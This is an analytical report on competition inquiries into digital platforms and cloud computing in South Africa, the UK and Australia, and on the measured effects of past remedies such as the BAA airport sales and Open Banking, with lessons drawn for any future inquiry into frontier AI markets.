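Markovitz, who directs a media think tank that made submissions to the inquiry, regards the outcome as a pragmatic settlement. Companies must submit yearly sworn statements that they have complied, and the Competition Tribunal can penalise persistent failures. Publishers also avoided years of litigation during which they would have received nothing. But the authority dropped two ideas that were in its provisional report. It did not order Meta and X to stop pushing down posts that link to news, because such an order would have required continuous supervision of their ranking systems. It also dropped a possible levy of 5% to 10% on search, social media and AI companies, after the Trump administration threatened countries that tax digital services.

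South Africa depends on larger jurisdictions to force any structural change to Google's advertising business. Its authority did not order one, but if the EU or the United States does, Google must extend the change to South Africa within six months.

### Three UK inquiries

The UK's first large digital inquiry was a market study of online platforms and advertising, which the CMA finished in July 2020. The CMA sent more than 100 legally binding demands for information and analysed every UK search on Google and Bing during one week, several billion in all. The CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020) found that Google had more than 90% of the £7.3 billion search advertising market and charged advertisers 30% to 40% more than Bing for comparable searches.

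The CMA traced this position partly to default settings. In 2019 Google paid about £1.2 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers in the UK, where it held the default on almost all mobile devices. Google also had data on far more searches and clicks than its rivals, which it could use to improve its results. Better results attracted more users, who generated more data. Facebook benefited from the size of its network, since people join the service their friends already use.

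Chambers' *Conclusions from the CMA’s market study into online platforms and digital advertising* reports that the CMA found the legal test for a full market investigation had been met but chose not to open one. It recommended instead that Parliament create a permanent regulator for the most powerful platforms, with an enforceable code of conduct. The regulator could restrict payments for defaults, make Google share search data with competitors, and separate parts of its advertising business. The CMA reasoned that problems in these markets change quickly, so a regulator must keep monitoring them and revising the rules. The UK's strategic market status (SMS) regime grew out of this proposal and took effect four and a half years later.

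The CMA then studied Apple's and Google's mobile systems in 2021 and 2022. The two companies' stores accounted for over 95% of app downloads in the UK in 2020. Hausfeld's *CMA’s market study on mobile ecosystems* explains that the CMA again chose not to open an investigation at first, because its orders might interfere with the work of the planned regulator. It later opened a narrower investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming, which streams games to a phone from a data centre. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA market investigation into mobile browsers, mobile engines, and cloud gaming services*, the Competition Appeal Tribunal quashed the decision to open that investigation in 2023. The CMA won on appeal and resumed work in January 2024.

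The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published its decision on mobile browsers in March 2025, almost four years after its mobile study began. By then it had taken evidence from 17 browser companies, 62 developers and 17 phone makers. Apple's Safari had an 88% share of browsing on iPhones, and Google's Chrome had 77% on Android phones. Only 16% of surveyed users had ever downloaded a browser other than the one that came with their phone.

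Most of the problems concerned Apple. It required every iPhone browser to run on its own browser engine, WebKit, the underlying code that determines how fast and secure a browser is, so rivals such as Mozilla could not offer features that WebKit did not support. Apple also gave its own browser, Safari, some functions long before competing browsers, including full-screen video almost four years earlier. Google shared with Apple its advertising revenue from searches in both Safari and Chrome on iPhones. Each company earned so much when people used the other's browser that neither had much reason to compete for those users.

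Apple argued that other browser engines could put users' security and privacy at risk. In *Mobile browsers and cloud gaming* (2025), the CMA accepted that the ban reduced the danger of outdated or insecure engines, but concluded that Apple could set minimum security standards instead. It also found that other engines were about as secure as WebKit, and that the ban prevented rivals from releasing security updates more often. Frontier AI developers may use a similar argument to defend restrictions on access to their models. Under the CMA's approach, an inquiry would ask whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same safety.

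Apple resolved some problems before the inquiry ended by dropping its effective ban on cloud gaming apps in January 2024 and later making it easier to change the default browser. The CMA then found no competition problem in cloud gaming. For browsers, it considered several remedies but thought there was a significant risk that they would fail if imposed under its market investigation powers. It recommended that its Board consider action under the SMS regime, and in October 2025 the Board designated Apple and Google as having SMS in their mobile platforms.

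Under the regime, the CMA has since imposed rules on how Google uses publishers' content in its AI-generated search summaries, according to the Open Markets Institute's *UK Publisher Protections a First in Holding Google Accountable*.

### Australia's platform inquiries

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has examined digital platforms for longer than either of the other authorities, but it could not issue orders at the end of an inquiry. Its first inquiry, completed in 2019, found that Google and Facebook had substantial market power. Its recommendations included rules for their dealings with news companies, and Parliament passed a law on news bargaining in 2021.

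From 2020 the ACCC ran a second inquiry, into digital platform services, and reported every six months on a different subject, such as app stores, web browsers or online marketplaces. It found that default settings and pre-installed software helped Google to stay dominant in search. In 2022 it recommended a new regime in which the government would designate powerful platforms and bind them to codes of conduct. The codes could cover self-preferencing, exclusive default deals, obstacles to switching, and unequal access to data. The inquiry closed with a final report in June 2025 (WavesBlog, 2025, *The ACCC Digital platform services inquiry wraps up*). The ACCC was still recommending the new regime at that point.

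### The problems that recur

The three authorities worked separately but found the same four problems, including default settings and self-preferencing. Most people leave defaults alone, so a company that pays to be the default or controls the device gains customers without offering a better product. Self-preferencing occurs when a company favours its own service on a platform that its rivals need, as Takealot did with the Buy Box and Apple did with Safari.

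Google gained a data advantage from its scale, since smaller search engines see fewer queries, and Takealot gained one from being able to watch its competitors' sales. Contracts made switching harder in some markets, and habit did in others. For example, the South African property site Property24 tied estate agents to discounted packages lasting several years, while many UK phone users did not know which browser they were using.

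All four appear in the OECD's list of risks for AI. But the platform inquiries had evidence of market shares that had been stable for years. Safari and Chrome had held high shares in the UK for at least five years, and Google had dominated search for longer. Since the lead among AI models keeps changing, an authority would have less evidence that a default or a data advantage had entrenched one developer. It might find more stability in chips and cloud computing.

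### Why most inquiries ended in recommendations

Five of these seven inquiries ended in recommendations, and the UK's separate investigation of cloud computing did too.

| Inquiry | Finished | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, digital platforms | 2019 | Recommendations to government |
| UK, online platforms and advertising | 2020 | Recommendations to government |
| UK, mobile ecosystems | 2022 | Recommendations, then a narrower investigation |
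| South Africa, online platforms | 2023 | Binding remedies, some of them after settlement |
| UK, mobile browsers and cloud gaming | 2025 | Recommendation to the CMA's Board |
| Australia, digital platform services | 2025 | Recommendations to government |
| South Africa, news media and platforms | 2025 | Negotiated binding terms, with remedies imposed on X |

A lack of legal power explains the Australian results but only partly explains the British ones. The CMA could have opened a full investigation in 2020 and issued orders on browsers in 2025. Both times, it decided that a permanent regulator would do the job better.

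South Africa neither had nor planned such a regulator, so the authority could not pass the problem on. The authority also saw inquiries as a way to act while the country's digital markets were still developing. It went from opening its platforms inquiry to issuing remedies in a little over two years, less than half the time the UK took to turn its 2020 recommendations into working powers. But it had to negotiate with the companies to make the remedies effective, and it took part of its remedy for Google from the EU.

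## What happened when the UK investigated cloud computing?

The UK's investigation of cloud computing is the closest precedent for an inquiry into AI compute, because AI developers without their own data centres rent from the same companies. Ofcom began the case with a market study in October 2022. By December 2026 it had led to a finding of harm to competition and to voluntary changes by the two largest providers, but no binding rule.

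### Ofcom's study and the reference to the CMA

Ofcom spent a year studying the cloud market. In its *Cloud services market study final report*, it warned that customers struggled to switch providers or use several at once, and that the leading companies could become entrenched as a result. On 5 October 2023 it referred the market to the CMA.

The CMA chose four members of its panel as the inquiry group, chaired by Kip Meek. The group originally had until April 2025 to finish, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*, but it took four more months. It published provisional findings on 28 January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July, according to the CMA's case page, *Cloud services market investigation*.

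The group examined infrastructure services, which provide raw processing, storage and networking, and platform services, which help customers build and run applications. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and this had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

### Concentration

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30% to 40% of infrastructure services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). In platform services, Microsoft had 20% to 30% and AWS had 10% to 20%. Google, the third-largest provider, had 5% to 10% of each category. These shares cover the UK and the European Economic Area together.

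A high share can be temporary, so the group also looked at each provider's capacity, its share of revenue flows and its success with new customers. These measures suggested the two leaders would keep their positions. For several years, both companies had also earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return that investors require. Prices were less informative, since some had risen and others had fallen.

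The group calculated that customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the competitive level. The 5% was an assumption, so the figure indicates the size of the market and is not an estimate of the harm.

### Barriers to switching

Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Large customers often use more than one provider but spend most of their money with a main one. Low switching could mean that customers are satisfied, so the group examined what it would cost them to leave.

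Cloud companies charge egress fees when customers move data out. The group found that these fees were highest, relative to total cloud spending, for small customers and customers that store a lot of data. The fees also gave providers less reason to compete for each other's customers.

Technical differences also make switching harder. Each provider has its own features and interfaces, so a customer may have to rewrite its applications and retrain its staff. Data takes time to travel between clouds, which can slow an application that runs on two of them. Many customers thought the drawbacks of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

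The group objected to only some of the practices that tie customers to a provider. It cleared committed spend agreements, in which customers promise to spend a certain amount, because rivals could profitably compete against them. It found no current harm from cloud credits, which let customers use services without paying, but warned that they could cause harm if they grew in value or scope.

### Microsoft's software licences

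Microsoft also sells software that many businesses run in the cloud, such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server. AWS and Google have to license these products from Microsoft, their competitor, to offer them to customers. The group asked whether Microsoft could use this position to weaken its rivals, whether it had an incentive to do so, and whether its practices had harmed competition (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). It answered yes to all three and called the result partial foreclosure, because AWS and Google could still compete.

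The group compared what Microsoft charged AWS and Google with what it charged customers of Azure, its own cloud. The two rivals sometimes paid more at wholesale than some Azure customers paid at retail. In the CMA's *Appendix T*, the group also estimated Microsoft's licensing costs, as a share of customers' spending, if it paid the same prices as its rivals. Customers who already owned licences usually could not transfer them to AWS or Google. They used some Microsoft products far more on Azure than on the other clouds.

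Microsoft replied to the provisional findings that Amazon and Google could compete profitably for these customers even on worst-case assumptions, and that the CMA had no representative evidence of harm to customers. The group accepted that it could not settle the question from profit margins, although it thought its estimates of the rivals' margins were consistent with partial foreclosure. Microsoft software may also be heavily used on Azure because businesses that like the software prefer Microsoft's cloud anyway, and the group concluded only that licensing explained part of the difference. The price comparison is stronger evidence, and an authority could use the same method if an AI developer charged competing application makers more for its model than it charged its own customers.

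### What the inquiry group said about AI

The group considered accelerated compute, meaning cloud services that run on AI chips. It found that Microsoft, AWS and Google were strong in this area, partly because of their partnerships with model developers, and that other cloud providers were much weaker. But it concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services.

Customers could not use accelerated compute as a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and the few that bought it were mainly AI developers. The three companies' revenue from selling access to AI models was growing but was still a small part of their business. AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider, though the group expected its importance to grow.

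These findings concern AI's effect on the general cloud market, not whether AI developers have enough choice when they rent chips. An inquiry into frontier AI would have to investigate that separately. It could start with the group's evidence that a new provider must spend heavily on data centres and servers and cannot recover much of that money if it fails, while the largest companies have lower average costs. The group added that the leaders' large investments in AI could benefit customers but also deter new competitors.

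AWS said the final decision disregarded clear evidence of strong competition, according to TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market*. In *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026), Microsoft called the market intensely competitive and pointed to large investments by Amazon, Google, Oracle and newer cloud companies. It also noted that Google grew faster than Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025. But Google started from a much smaller share, so it could grow faster for some time and still be a distant third.

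### Why the group made no orders

The group found three adverse effects on competition, arising from concentration and barriers to entry, from barriers to switching and using several clouds, and from Microsoft's licensing. It could therefore have issued orders.

The CMA put structural measures aside early. In June 2024 it said it was not inclined to prioritise separating the companies' businesses, as ISPreview's *Competition Watchdog Goes Soft on Structural Remedies for UK Cloud Market* (2024) reported. It then considered behavioural remedies. *Appendix W* to its provisional findings discusses eight for the technical barriers, including common technical standards, direct connections between data centres and training courses that do not favour one provider.

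The group saw three risks in the proposals for common standards. It might be unable to define the rule in enough detail because it would have to decide, for example, which companies and services to include, which standard to use and who would keep that standard up to date. The rule might also distort the market, and the CMA might struggle to check compliance.

The companies disagreed about which remedies would work. AWS argued that a standard that was ideal when a regulator set it might not suit later problems. Microsoft wanted the CMA to rely on open-source software groups, and said broad principles could be even worse than standards because someone would have to interpret them in daily business decisions. Google opposed market-wide remedies but wanted action on Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages users' identities and access. Vodafone thought standards could help in mature services,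 where technology changes less.

The group recommended that the CMA's Board prioritise SMS investigations into the cloud businesses of Microsoft and AWS. It preferred rules that the CMA could revise, partly because they would reduce the risk of conflict with the EU's Data Act, which regulates switching between cloud providers. The group described its recommendations as "the only effective remedy capable of comprehensively addressing" the harm, but acknowledged some uncertainty about whether they would take effect.

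This reasoning is more persuasive for technical standards than for egress fees. A fee cap is fairly easy to write and check, and the Data Act was already a model. The group could have ordered a cap without waiting for the Board, though separate orders for each problem might have been harder to coordinate.

### The March 2026 commitments

The CMA's Board decided against opening strategic market status (SMS) investigations into cloud services. *Actions on cloud and business software*, published on 31 March 2026, sets out steps that AWS and Microsoft had taken or promised after discussions with CMA staff. Both agreed to put free switching into UK customers' contracts. Customers would have at least 180 days to move their data without paying egress fees, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. They could also qualify for free switching by moving a single service.

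The companies promised to charge customers who use several clouds no more than the cost of transferring data between them. They also promised direct connections between their data centres and those of rivals, and a process for competitors to request that products work together. They agreed to extend relevant EU standards to the UK and to give the CMA data on how many customers used the new arrangements.

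The CMA said it was not yet clear whether these changes would give customers more choice. It also found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, which was one reason it decided to investigate the company's business software instead.

| Problem the inquiry group found | Response from the companies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | Free switching, and transfers between clouds at cost | Voluntary terms, now in UK contracts |
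| Technical barriers | Direct connections and a process for requests | The CMA wants further steps |
| Microsoft's licensing | No material progress by March 2026 | SMS decision due by February 2027 |
| Concentration and barriers to entry | No direct measure | No direct measure |

The Board's other reason was that companies were adding AI assistants to familiar office software, and it wanted customers to be able to combine products from different suppliers. It also cited the government's view that the UK cannot "own the AI stack", especially expensive layers such as infrastructure, and should concentrate on strengths such as applications. If the Board applied the same priorities to frontier AI, it might act on the software built on models before chips or data centres.

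Members of Parliament raised wider concerns about the UK's dependence on a few foreign cloud providers. The CMA replied that resilience, technological sovereignty and security policy involved trade-offs for the government to make. It said it could contribute only indirectly, for example by making it easier to use several providers in case one failed.

### The investigation of Microsoft and the latest steps

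The CMA opened its SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026, and on 16 October it proposed a designation that would cover Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. The CMA wants to look early at how Microsoft licenses software to rival cloud providers and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than its Copilot assistant, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*.

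Microsoft disagreed with the proposal and said that all its products, including Copilot, were open and worked with others. It welcomed the CMA's view that its cloud position did not warrant a designation. But the CMA has not ruled out a full SMS investigation into cloud services.

On the same day, the CMA published its first progress report on the March commitments. AWS and Microsoft had begun connecting their data centres directly to their rivals', starting with Google, and had dropped fees for customers who moved their data to another provider. Both offered AI tools to help with the move. The CMA asked them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds, and easier to move systems between providers. It plans another report in spring 2027.

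On 19 November the CMA called for evidence on two technologies that affect switching between cloud providers (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). They are identity and access management, which controls who can use a system, and Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines. Developers had until 3 December to reply, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

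| Date | Step | Months from reference, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2022 | Ofcom opens its market study | 12 before |
| 5 October 2023 | Ofcom refers the market to the CMA | 0 |
| 28 January 2025 | Provisional findings | 16 |
| 31 July 2025 | Final decision | 22 |
| 31 March 2026 | Voluntary commitments; no cloud SMS investigation | 30 |
| 14 May 2026 | SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software | 31 |
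| 16 October 2026 | Proposed designation and cloud progress report | 36 |
| 19 November 2026 | Call for evidence | 37 |
| 2 December 2026 | CMA publishes responses on the proposed designation | 38 |
| 13 February 2027 | Deadline for the designation decision | 40 |

After 38 months, the reference had not led the CMA to impose any binding rule. The contract terms give customers legal rights, but the companies adopted the terms voluntarily. Including Ofcom's study, the case had lasted 50 months, while the ordinary process allows 46 even when it ends in an order.

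If the CMA designated Microsoft, it would still have to write and consult on rules for the company. It had consulted on its first search rules by the end of March 2026, more than five months after designating Google for search. At a similar pace, the first rule for Microsoft would come no earlier than July 2027, about 45 months after the reference.

### Proportionate negotiation or a finding without a remedy?

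The CMA defends its approach as the quickest way to help customers. Eight months after the final decision, both companies had agreed to make switching cheaper, and the CMA could still take formal action. A cloud SMS investigation could have taken nine months before the CMA could impose any rules. The threat of an investigation may also have made the companies more willing to negotiate.

Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the Board's choice a surprise and raises the question of whether the CMA is underusing its new powers. The inquiry group had recommended investigating both companies, but the Board did not have to do so. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* stresses that the group had proposed no remedies under its own powers. No order was therefore in place when the Board declined to investigate.

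In May 2025 CFSL (2025), a coalition that campaigns on software licensing, warned of delay and argued that the CMA already had sound findings and effective remedies for Microsoft's practices. After the final decision, the Balanced Economy Project's *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition* predicted another 12 to 18 months between Board approval of an SMS investigation and any meaningful intervention. The Board has not approved an SMS investigation into cloud services. An opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, calls for enforceable commitments, arguing that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions.

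Negotiation has achieved the most on egress fees and the least on licensing, where Microsoft had more to lose from concessions. It has also barely changed the concentration of infrastructure. Easier switching may help smaller providers win customers, but it does not reduce the cost of building a data centre, which is the main barrier in AI compute.

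## Did the remedies from market inquiries work?

Authorities have measured the effects of only some market inquiry remedies. UK law does not require the CMA to evaluate a remedy after an investigation, and the CMA has done so only occasionally, according to Copenhagen Economics. The most detailed evidence comes from the break-up of a British airport company and an order that made British banks share customers' data. There is less evidence on digital platforms. The large consumer savings that the CMA publishes each year are forecasts.

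### The CMA's yearly benefit figures

Every year the CMA estimates how much money its work saves consumers. In July 2026 it put the average at £3.3 billion a year over three financial years (CMA, 2026). Its relevant costs averaged £133.6 million, so it claimed almost £25 of benefit for each £1 it spent, against a government target of £10. Market studies and market investigations accounted for £1.57 billion of the estimated yearly savings, nearly half the total.

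CMA staff make these estimates as soon as a case closes. They multiply the affected businesses' turnover by the price increase they expect the remedy to remove or prevent, and by the number of years the harm would otherwise have lasted. They discount future savings by 3.5% a year. If a case produced no evidence on prices, they use cautious rules of thumb from earlier research. If the CMA only made a recommendation, they may reduce the figure to reflect the chance that nobody carries it out.

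Suppose the CMA imposes a remedy in a market worth £1 billion a year, expects prices to fall by 2%, and assumes that the problem would have lasted another three years. The estimated saving is £20 million a year, or about £56 million in total after discounting. If prices then fell by only 1%, the actual benefit would be half as large, but the CMA would still have reported £56 million because it made the estimate before anyone could observe the new prices.

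The 2025–26 figures include the vets inquiry, which closed in the last month of that financial year, when its remedies had hardly begun. They also include part of the expected benefit of the cloud commitments, although the CMA did not yet know whether the commitments would give customers more choice.

The CMA considers its totals conservative because they leave out most of the deterrent effect of its work and any gains in productivity. An outside economist, Franco Mariuzzo of the University of East Anglia, reviewed them. But the CMA keeps its estimates for individual cases confidential, so outsiders can't compare its forecasts with what happened later. The totals help to show whether the CMA picks markets large enough to justify its budget, but they are poor evidence that any particular remedy worked.

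### The sale of BAA's airports

The best-known structural remedy came from the Competition Commission's inquiry into BAA. The company owned seven UK airports, which handled 62% of the country's passengers and had 81% of London's runway capacity. It ran its London airports as one system, with Heathrow for business and long-haul travellers, Gatwick for holidaymakers and Stansted for low-cost airlines. BAA had little to gain if one of its airports took an airline from another, but a separate owner of Gatwick would have a strong incentive to win airlines from the other airports.

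After the inquiry ended in March 2009, BAA sold Gatwick that year, Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in 2013. The three airports were worth £3.8 billion in total when sold. The CMA had an agreement with the government to examine two of its past decisions a year, and in 2015 it chose this case and hired the consultancy ICF to estimate the effects.

Smithers, Dubuis and colleagues at ICF (2016), in *Evaluation of the 2009 Competition Commission's BAA airports market investigation remedies*, compared passenger numbers at the three airports that were sold with those at other UK airports, before and after each sale. All the airports had been through the same financial crisis and growth of low-cost flying, so if the sold airports pulled ahead only after changing hands, the sale is a more likely cause. The researchers also allowed for long-term trends and fixed differences between airports.

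They estimated that passenger numbers at the sold airports rose by 9% to 12% more than at the others, or between 25 and 34 million extra journeys by 2015. Heathrow and Glasgow compete directly with the sold airports, so the sales may have changed them too. Leaving these two out of the comparison raised the estimate to as much as 15%.

| Airports in the comparison group | Extra passengers at the sold airports | Estimated benefit to 2015 | Projected benefit to 2020 |
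|---|---|---|---|
| Other UK airports, including Heathrow and Glasgow | 9% to 12% | £295 million | £607 million |
| Other UK airports, without Heathrow and Glasgow | Up to 15% | £422 million | About £870 million |

BAA spent £95 million on the airport sales, mostly on separating computer systems and paying advisers. Even on the lower estimate, the benefits to passengers had exceeded that cost before the end of 2012, according to the CMA's *BAA airports* (2016). The CMA's press release gave only the £870 million figure, which combines the highest estimate with a five-year projection.

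The monetary estimates have a weaker basis than the passenger numbers. ICF did not measure whether fares fell. It took its estimate of extra journeys and applied values from earlier research on what travellers gain from better connections and lower travel costs. It also could not observe what most airlines pay to use an airport, because the published price lists apply only to unplanned landings. ICF found no statistically significant improvement in efficiency and had too little data to test service quality in the same way.

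Other changes happened at the same time. A new law, which the inquiry had influenced, relaxed the regulation of some airports from 2014. Smithers and colleagues wrote that they could not attribute the benefits specifically to the inquiry, although their interviews with airports and airlines suggested that it had contributed. But the CMA called the inquiry the main driver of the growth. Four of the 28 organisations it interviewed, including two large airlines, doubted that the remedies had affected the degree of competition.

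Later evidence on prices is mixed. *An exploratory analysis of the effects of ownership change on airport competition* (Pagliari and Graham, 2019) studied Edinburgh and Glasgow airports from 2006 to 2017. Traffic and the number of routes increased at both airports, and some measures of efficiency and service improved. But published charges also rose, while average revenue from airline charges went up at Edinburgh and down at Glasgow. With only two airports and no comparison group, the study could not isolate the effect of the sale. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that new competition will lower every price.

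Oxera's *Evaluation of the Competition Commission's BAA airports market investigation* (2018) concluded that passengers received many of the benefits the Competition Commission had expected. Gatwick paid for the study to inform a CMA review of the remedies, so it had an interest in the result.

The sales would probably have achieved more if London's airports had had room to grow. In 2009 the Competition Commission expected up to two new runways in south-east England, but the government had approved none by 2016. Heathrow told the CMA that more than 30 additional airlines wanted to fly from the airport but could not. Airlines can bargain for lower charges by threatening to move, but this doesn't work if the other airports are full. Breaking up data centre owners would be limited in the same way during a shortage of AI chips.

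### The brewers and their pubs

An older structural remedy turned out less well. In 1989 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission (MMC), a forerunner of the Competition Commission, examined the beer market. Large brewers owned thousands of "tied" pubs, which had to buy the owner's beer. The MMC concluded that this kept out rival brewers and new pub companies, and recommended that each of the largest brewers sell all but 2,000 of its pubs.

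The government's Beer Orders were weaker than the inquiry's plan. A brewer only had to free from the tie half of its pubs beyond the first 2,000. Warren (1994), in *Simulating the Effects of Regulatory Change in the UK Pubs Industry*, calculates that a brewer with 6,200 pubs, the average among the largest, had to free 2,100, while the inquiry's plan would have made it sell 4,200.

Brewers eventually gave up 14,000 pubs. The inquiry had promised lower prices and more choice, but Slade (1998), in *Beer and the Tie*, points out that retail prices rose in the years that followed. Taxes and costs also affect the price of beer, so the rise alone does not prove that the sales backfired, but the promised benefit did not arrive. Many pubs ended up in new chains, two of which owned many hundreds of sites each by 1994. Selling assets helps customers only if the new owners have a reason to compete for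 their business.

### Open Banking

The CMA's most ambitious behavioural remedy came from its retail banking inquiry, which ended in August 2016. Few customers switched banks, and the market shares of the four largest had barely changed in years. In February 2017 the CMA ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data securely with other banks and independent apps. An app could then compare accounts based on a customer's actual spending, or make payments directly from the customer's account.

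This needed a common technical standard, so that an app developer could write one connection instead of nine. The order required the nine banks to create and pay for a new body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, to write the standard. A trustee led the body and checked whether the banks complied. The order set out the main goals and left the technical details to the trustee, subject to the CMA's approval.

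After a complaint, an independent investigation concluded in 2021 that the trustee had not ensured that the new body was properly managed. The CMA then asked one of its non-executive directors to examine the CMA's own part in the failure. The resulting review, *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (Baker, 2022), found that the CMA had badly underestimated the project. It had expected the work to take about two years and the new body to cost no more than £20 million. Five years later the work was still going on, and the cost had passed £150 million.

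Three to six CMA staff oversaw all this alongside other duties. For most of the trustee's time in office, the company behind the new body had only two board members. In late 2019 the trustee recommended adding an independent director, but CMA staff deferred the question to a later discussion of Open Banking's future and did not raise it with senior managers. Nobody had planned a point for the CMA to reconsider the arrangement, even after the timetable slipped in 2017 and again in 2018.

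Baker nonetheless judged the technical work a success and partly credited the loosely worded order. The trustee could adjust the standard as the technology developed, without the CMA having to rewrite the order each time. But banks and other companies argued over what the order covered. The UK's cloud inquiry later rejected common standards, partly because it might be unable to define them in enough detail. Open Banking suggests that an authority can leave the detail to a specialist body if it supervises that body properly.

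### Uptake and competition after Open Banking

Use of Open Banking grew slowly at first. The share of consumers and businesses using it rose from one in 17 in March 2021 to one in five in March 2025, according to the *Open Banking Impact Report* (2025), which draws on data from the nine banks and is published by Open Banking Limited, the company that runs the system. By November 2025 there were 16.56 million connections and almost 33 million payments a month (Open Banking Limited, 2026). The company often calls these connections "users", but a person who uses three apps counts three times (Open Banking Limited, 2026, *Open Banking in 2025*). Total payments passed one billion in the summer of 2026 (Rolfe, 2026, *UK Open Banking passes One Billion payments milestone*).

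Not all of this growth is due to the CMA. An EU directive, which the UK was also carrying out, required banks to give other companies access to payment accounts from January 2018, so some of these services would have existed without the inquiry. The CMA added a single standard and a body to maintain it, but there is no way to observe how much growth the directive would have produced without them.

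Economists have begun to study open banking's effect on competition. *Customer data access and fintech entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies and that investment in financial technology companies rose after adoption. Using UK data, it also found that small businesses used open banking to borrow from new lenders, and that consumers used it to get financial advice and credit.

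In the paper's economic model, when customers share data to get advice, everyone benefits from new companies and better products. When they share it to borrow, more lenders can compete, because a new lender can judge a borrower's risk as well as the borrower's own bank can. But borrowers who are expensive to serve pay more, and so do those who prefer to keep their data private. The gains in competition are real but smaller than the uptake figures might suggest.

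None of this shows whether the largest banks now compete harder for current accounts, the problem that prompted the inquiry. TechRound reported that research promoted by Open Banking Limited estimates the benefit to the economy so far at £8.3 billion. That figure comes from a model, and the company has an interest in it. Baker recommended that the CMA commit to evaluating complex remedies like open banking.

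### Remedies for digital platforms

The evidence from South Africa's 2023 orders concerns compliance more than results. Takealot's compliance with its order does not show whether independent sellers are better off. Finding out would require comparing their sales, prices and fees before and after the change. The answer would still be uncertain, because Amazon opened its South African store in May 2024 and gave sellers another outlet at about the same time.

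South Africa's remedies for news publishers are only a year old, and Google's payments run for five years. The yearly sworn statements will show whether the companies have paid and offered the promised tools, but not whether newsrooms have become more secure.

Australia's news bargaining law of 2021 lets the government designate a platform, which must then negotiate payment with publishers. If the talks fail, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers. Google and Meta signed deals with many publishers, largely to avoid designation. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals.

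The law moved money to publishers, but part of that money depended on a company's willingness to keep paying. The deals are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each publisher received or how many journalists the payments supported. The UK's cloud commitments are also voluntary, but the usage data that AWS and Microsoft agreed to supply should make a proper evaluation possible in a few years.

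### The UK's review of 33 old remedies

In January 2026 the CMA began to review 33 remedies from inquiries that it or its predecessors had completed, the oldest dating from 1987. It aimed to reduce the burden on more than 10,000 businesses. On 4 November the CMA (2026) announced its decision on 31 of them. It removed 23, changed two and kept six. The other two, on motor insurance and retail banking, were still undecided in late November, after the CMA published a revised proposal on the 16th. The review left out the Open Banking part of the banking order.

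By law, the CMA had to decide whether a remedy was no longer appropriate because circumstances had changed. Its provisional decision from August, *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026), gives four examples of such changes: new competitors may have entered the market, the remedy may have outlived the problem, a newer law may cover the same ground, or the businesses under the remedy may have left the market. A remedy that fixed its market could be removed for the same reason as one that never had any effect, so these 23 cases are not necessarily failures.

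Tour operators, for example, had threatened to stop supplying package holidays to travel agents that offered customers extras such as free insurance, and a 1987 order banned this. Since then, customers have moved online, where they can compare holidays from many companies. The Competition Act 1998 also covers many such restrictions. The trade association for travel agents and tour operators told the CMA that the practice was no longer widespread, although it still sometimes had to remind members of the ban. The order may have helped to make the practice less common, or online booking may have done so anyway. The CMA removed the order without needing to establish which.

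One remedy in the review failed. In 1989 the only significant UK supplier of certain opium-based ingredients for medicines agreed to publish a list of maximum prices, after an inquiry found it overcharged some customers. When the Office of Fair Trading, another predecessor of the CMA, checked in 2006, the company was still charging some customers more than others. Government licences still restricted imports, so customers could not switch to another supplier. Yet the price list remained compulsory for another 20 years.

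The six remedies that the CMA kept include rules on local buses, bulk gas for homes and the service that moves current accounts between banks. The CMA still considers them appropriate, but it did not measure their effects on prices or choice. The share of remedies removed is therefore not a failure rate, also because the CMA chose which ones to review.

### Do structural remedies work better?

Many competition specialists prefer structural remedies because a sale, unlike a rule about conduct, needs no lasting enforcement. The BAA inquiry seems to support this view. It also imposed a behavioural remedy on Aberdeen airport, which had to report financial information and consult airlines about investment. ICF found signs that the airport's charges were rising more slowly, but no evidence that the remedy was the cause.

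The comparison with Gatwick is unfair, though, because Aberdeen is so far from other large cities that a new owner would have faced no more competition than BAA did. Authorities tend to use behavioural remedies where a sale would not help, so if these remedies have a worse record, part of the reason may be that the cases are harder.

The beer inquiry counts against the general claim, since a very large transfer of ownership did not lower prices. Open Banking does too, since selling bank branches would not have given customers a way to share their data with an app. But although the Open Banking order succeeded technically, it cost more than seven times the forecast, and the CMA had to rescue it from poor management. There are too few well-measured cases to rank the remedies, and the evidence is more useful for identifying the conditions each kind needs.

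A behavioural remedy needs someone to run it. The banks paid for a body with the technical skill to write a standard and the freedom to update it, but supervision of that body was the weakest part of the design. The CMA has drawn a similar lesson for mergers. According to JD Supra's *A more flexible approach?*, it is now more likely to accept promises about conduct if they last for a limited time, a regulator or independent trustee can monitor them, and the market is transparent enough for customers and rivals to spot a breach.

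Rules that make companies publish information work only if customers can act on it. Buyers of opium ingredients could read the price list but had no other supplier. Pet owners usually have another vet within reach, so the remedies for vets have a better chance of working.

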